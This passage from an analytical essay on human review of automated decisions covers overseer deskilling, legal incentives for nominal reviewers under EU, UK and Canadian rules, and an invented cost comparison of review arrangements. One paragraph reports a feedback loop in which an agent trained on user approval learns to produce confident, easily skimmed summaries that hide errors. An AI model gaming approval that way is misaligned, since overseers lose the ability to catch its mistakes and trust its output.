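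### Overseers who lose their skills

A reviewer who passes Green's test may later fail it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that overseeing AI agents erodes the skills that oversight requires. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", the idea that the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

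Someone overseeing an AI agent has to follow its plan, the tools it uses and the results of each step, often faster than anyone can read. The overseer also gradually stops paying attention to the agent's repeated requests for permission to continue. Overseers do less of the underlying work themselves, and they get worse at judging it. A benefits officer who approves an agent's assessments for three years may no longer be able to calculate a claimant's income from the original documents.

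Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may train an agent on user approval as a sign of success. Tired overseers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so the agent learns to produce more of them, which makes later errors harder to notice. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever approval stops being a reliable sign that an action was checked well.

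This is a position paper, and its evidence is mostly indirect. It draws on older research into automation, developers' accounts of their own fatigue, and studies of people who used AI for other tasks, including one that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. None of this evidence shows how quickly a claims officer's judgement declines, or whether it recovers with practice. Mitchell and colleagues address the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that users evaluate a search result, but must authorise an agent's actions while a long plan is still unfolding. This difference is real but doesn't establish how large the loss of skill will be.

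If they are right, a trial before adoption would make the system look better than it is, because it would test officers who learned the job without it. The agency would have to repeat the trial every year or two and include staff who have never worked unaided. Mitchell and colleagues recommend several of the measures in the EDPS checklist, including planted errors, rotation and regular unaided work. They add that the overseer should not benefit from approval, and that employers should drop output targets that discourage scrutiny. They also acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance.

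### When adding a reviewer removes safeguards

Article 22(3), and Article 22C, which the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added to UK law, give people a right to human intervention only when a decision is solely automated. An organisation that adds a meaningful reviewer no longer has to offer that right. This makes sense if the reviewer does the job well, because a human has already considered the person's case. If the reviewer only appears to consider it, the person gets no real review, and their right to one goes unrecognised.

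Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications a year and its software refuses 3,000. If the lender admits that the decisions are automated, and 5% of refused applicants ask for human review, it must review 150 cases, which takes 75 hours at half an hour each. If it instead has an employee click through all 10,000 files at ten seconds each, this takes about 28 hours, and the lender can claim that a human made every decision. A real review of ten minutes per file would take 1,667 hours.

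Pretending to review decisions is therefore the cheapest option for a lender unless someone detects it. The pretence is unlawful if the lender denies applicants safeguards that the law still requires, but a refused applicant can't easily find out how long the employee spent on the decision. The law thus gives careless lenders a reason to add a nominal reviewer, and even a careful lender has reason to question paying for 1,667 hours of review.

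Canada's directive largely avoids this problem. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive covers partial as well as full automation, including cases where an officer makes the final decision after seeing a score, recommendation or summary. Adding an officer doesn't exempt a department from its duties to assess the system, test it and explain its decisions. But the directive binds only federal institutions, and it doesn't cover some of those, such as the Canada Revenue Agency.

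The EU AI Act creates a weaker version of the same incentive. Under Article 6(3), a provider can decide that a system in a listed field is not high-risk, for example if it only checks a completed human assessment and is not meant to replace or influence it without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias can lead such a tool to influence decisions whatever its intended purpose, and that no authority checks the provider's assessment before the tool goes on sale. This exemption is narrower for scores about individuals, because the Act always treats a system in these fields as high-risk if it profiles people.

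Legislators could remove the incentive to employ nominal reviewers by letting people contest any high-impact decision that involved an automated score. Organisations with careful reviewers would bear some extra cost, although probably not much if few people appeal.

### The cost of full review, selection and appeal

Reviewing 10,000 files for ten minutes each would take one full-time employee about a year. Whether the review is worthwhile depends on how many errors it corrects, how many it introduces, and what else the office could do with the hours.

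In this invented example, the score is wrong in 1,000 of the 10,000 files, with 600 wrongful refusals and 400 wrongful approvals. A reviewer with ten minutes per file corrects half of the wrong scores they examine and wrongly overturns 2% of the right ones. The office could instead select 2,000 doubtful files for review, which contain 500 of the wrong scores. Or it could wait for appeals and receive 150, 60 of them from people it wrongly refused. An appeal takes half an hour, and the reviewer corrects 80% of the errors because the person supplies new evidence.

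| Arrangement | Files reviewed | Hours | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 10,000 | 1,667 | 500 | 180 | 320 |
| Selection of doubtful files | 2,000 | 333 | 250 | 30 | 220 |
| Selection at random | 2,000 | 333 | 100 | 36 | 64 |
| Appeal only | 150 | 75 | 48 | 2 | 46 |

Reviewing only the doubtful files achieves about two thirds of the net gain of full review in a fifth of the time. Reviewing the other 8,000 files would take another 1,333 hours and add a net 100 correct decisions, or about 13 hours for each. At £30 an hour, each additional correct decision would cost about £400, which seems reasonable for preventing the wrongful loss of a year's benefits but high for correcting a small credit limit.

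The advantage disappears if the office can't tell which files are doubtful, as the random selection shows. An office that chooses files by the system's own confidence scores will miss the cases where the system is wrong but its confidence score is high.

Appeals cost little, but they leave 552 of the 600 wrongful refusals in place. The claimants who most need a correction may also be the least able to appeal. If only 0.2% of refused claimants appealed, the rate alleged in the nH Predict lawsuit, the office would receive six appeals. Appeals also correct none of the wrongful approvals, because claimants who receive money have no reason to appeal.

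If the reviewers performed like the benefits officers, whose overrides reduced the number of correct decisions by a net 6 per 1,000 files, the office would spend 1,667 hours on full review and make 60 more errors than if it had followed the score alone.

An office could combine the approaches. Reviewing the 2,000 doubtful files, auditing a random tenth of the rest and hearing 150 appeals would take about 540 hours, a third of the time for full review. The office could use the random audit to check whether it was selecting the right files. But most of the 8,000 unselected decisions would remain solely automated, because spot checks don't count as human involvement in the cases nobody checked. In the EU and the UK, the office would need a lawful basis for automating those decisions and would have to provide the safeguards. At Levels III and IV in Canada, it could not use this arrangement, because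 a human has to make every final decision.
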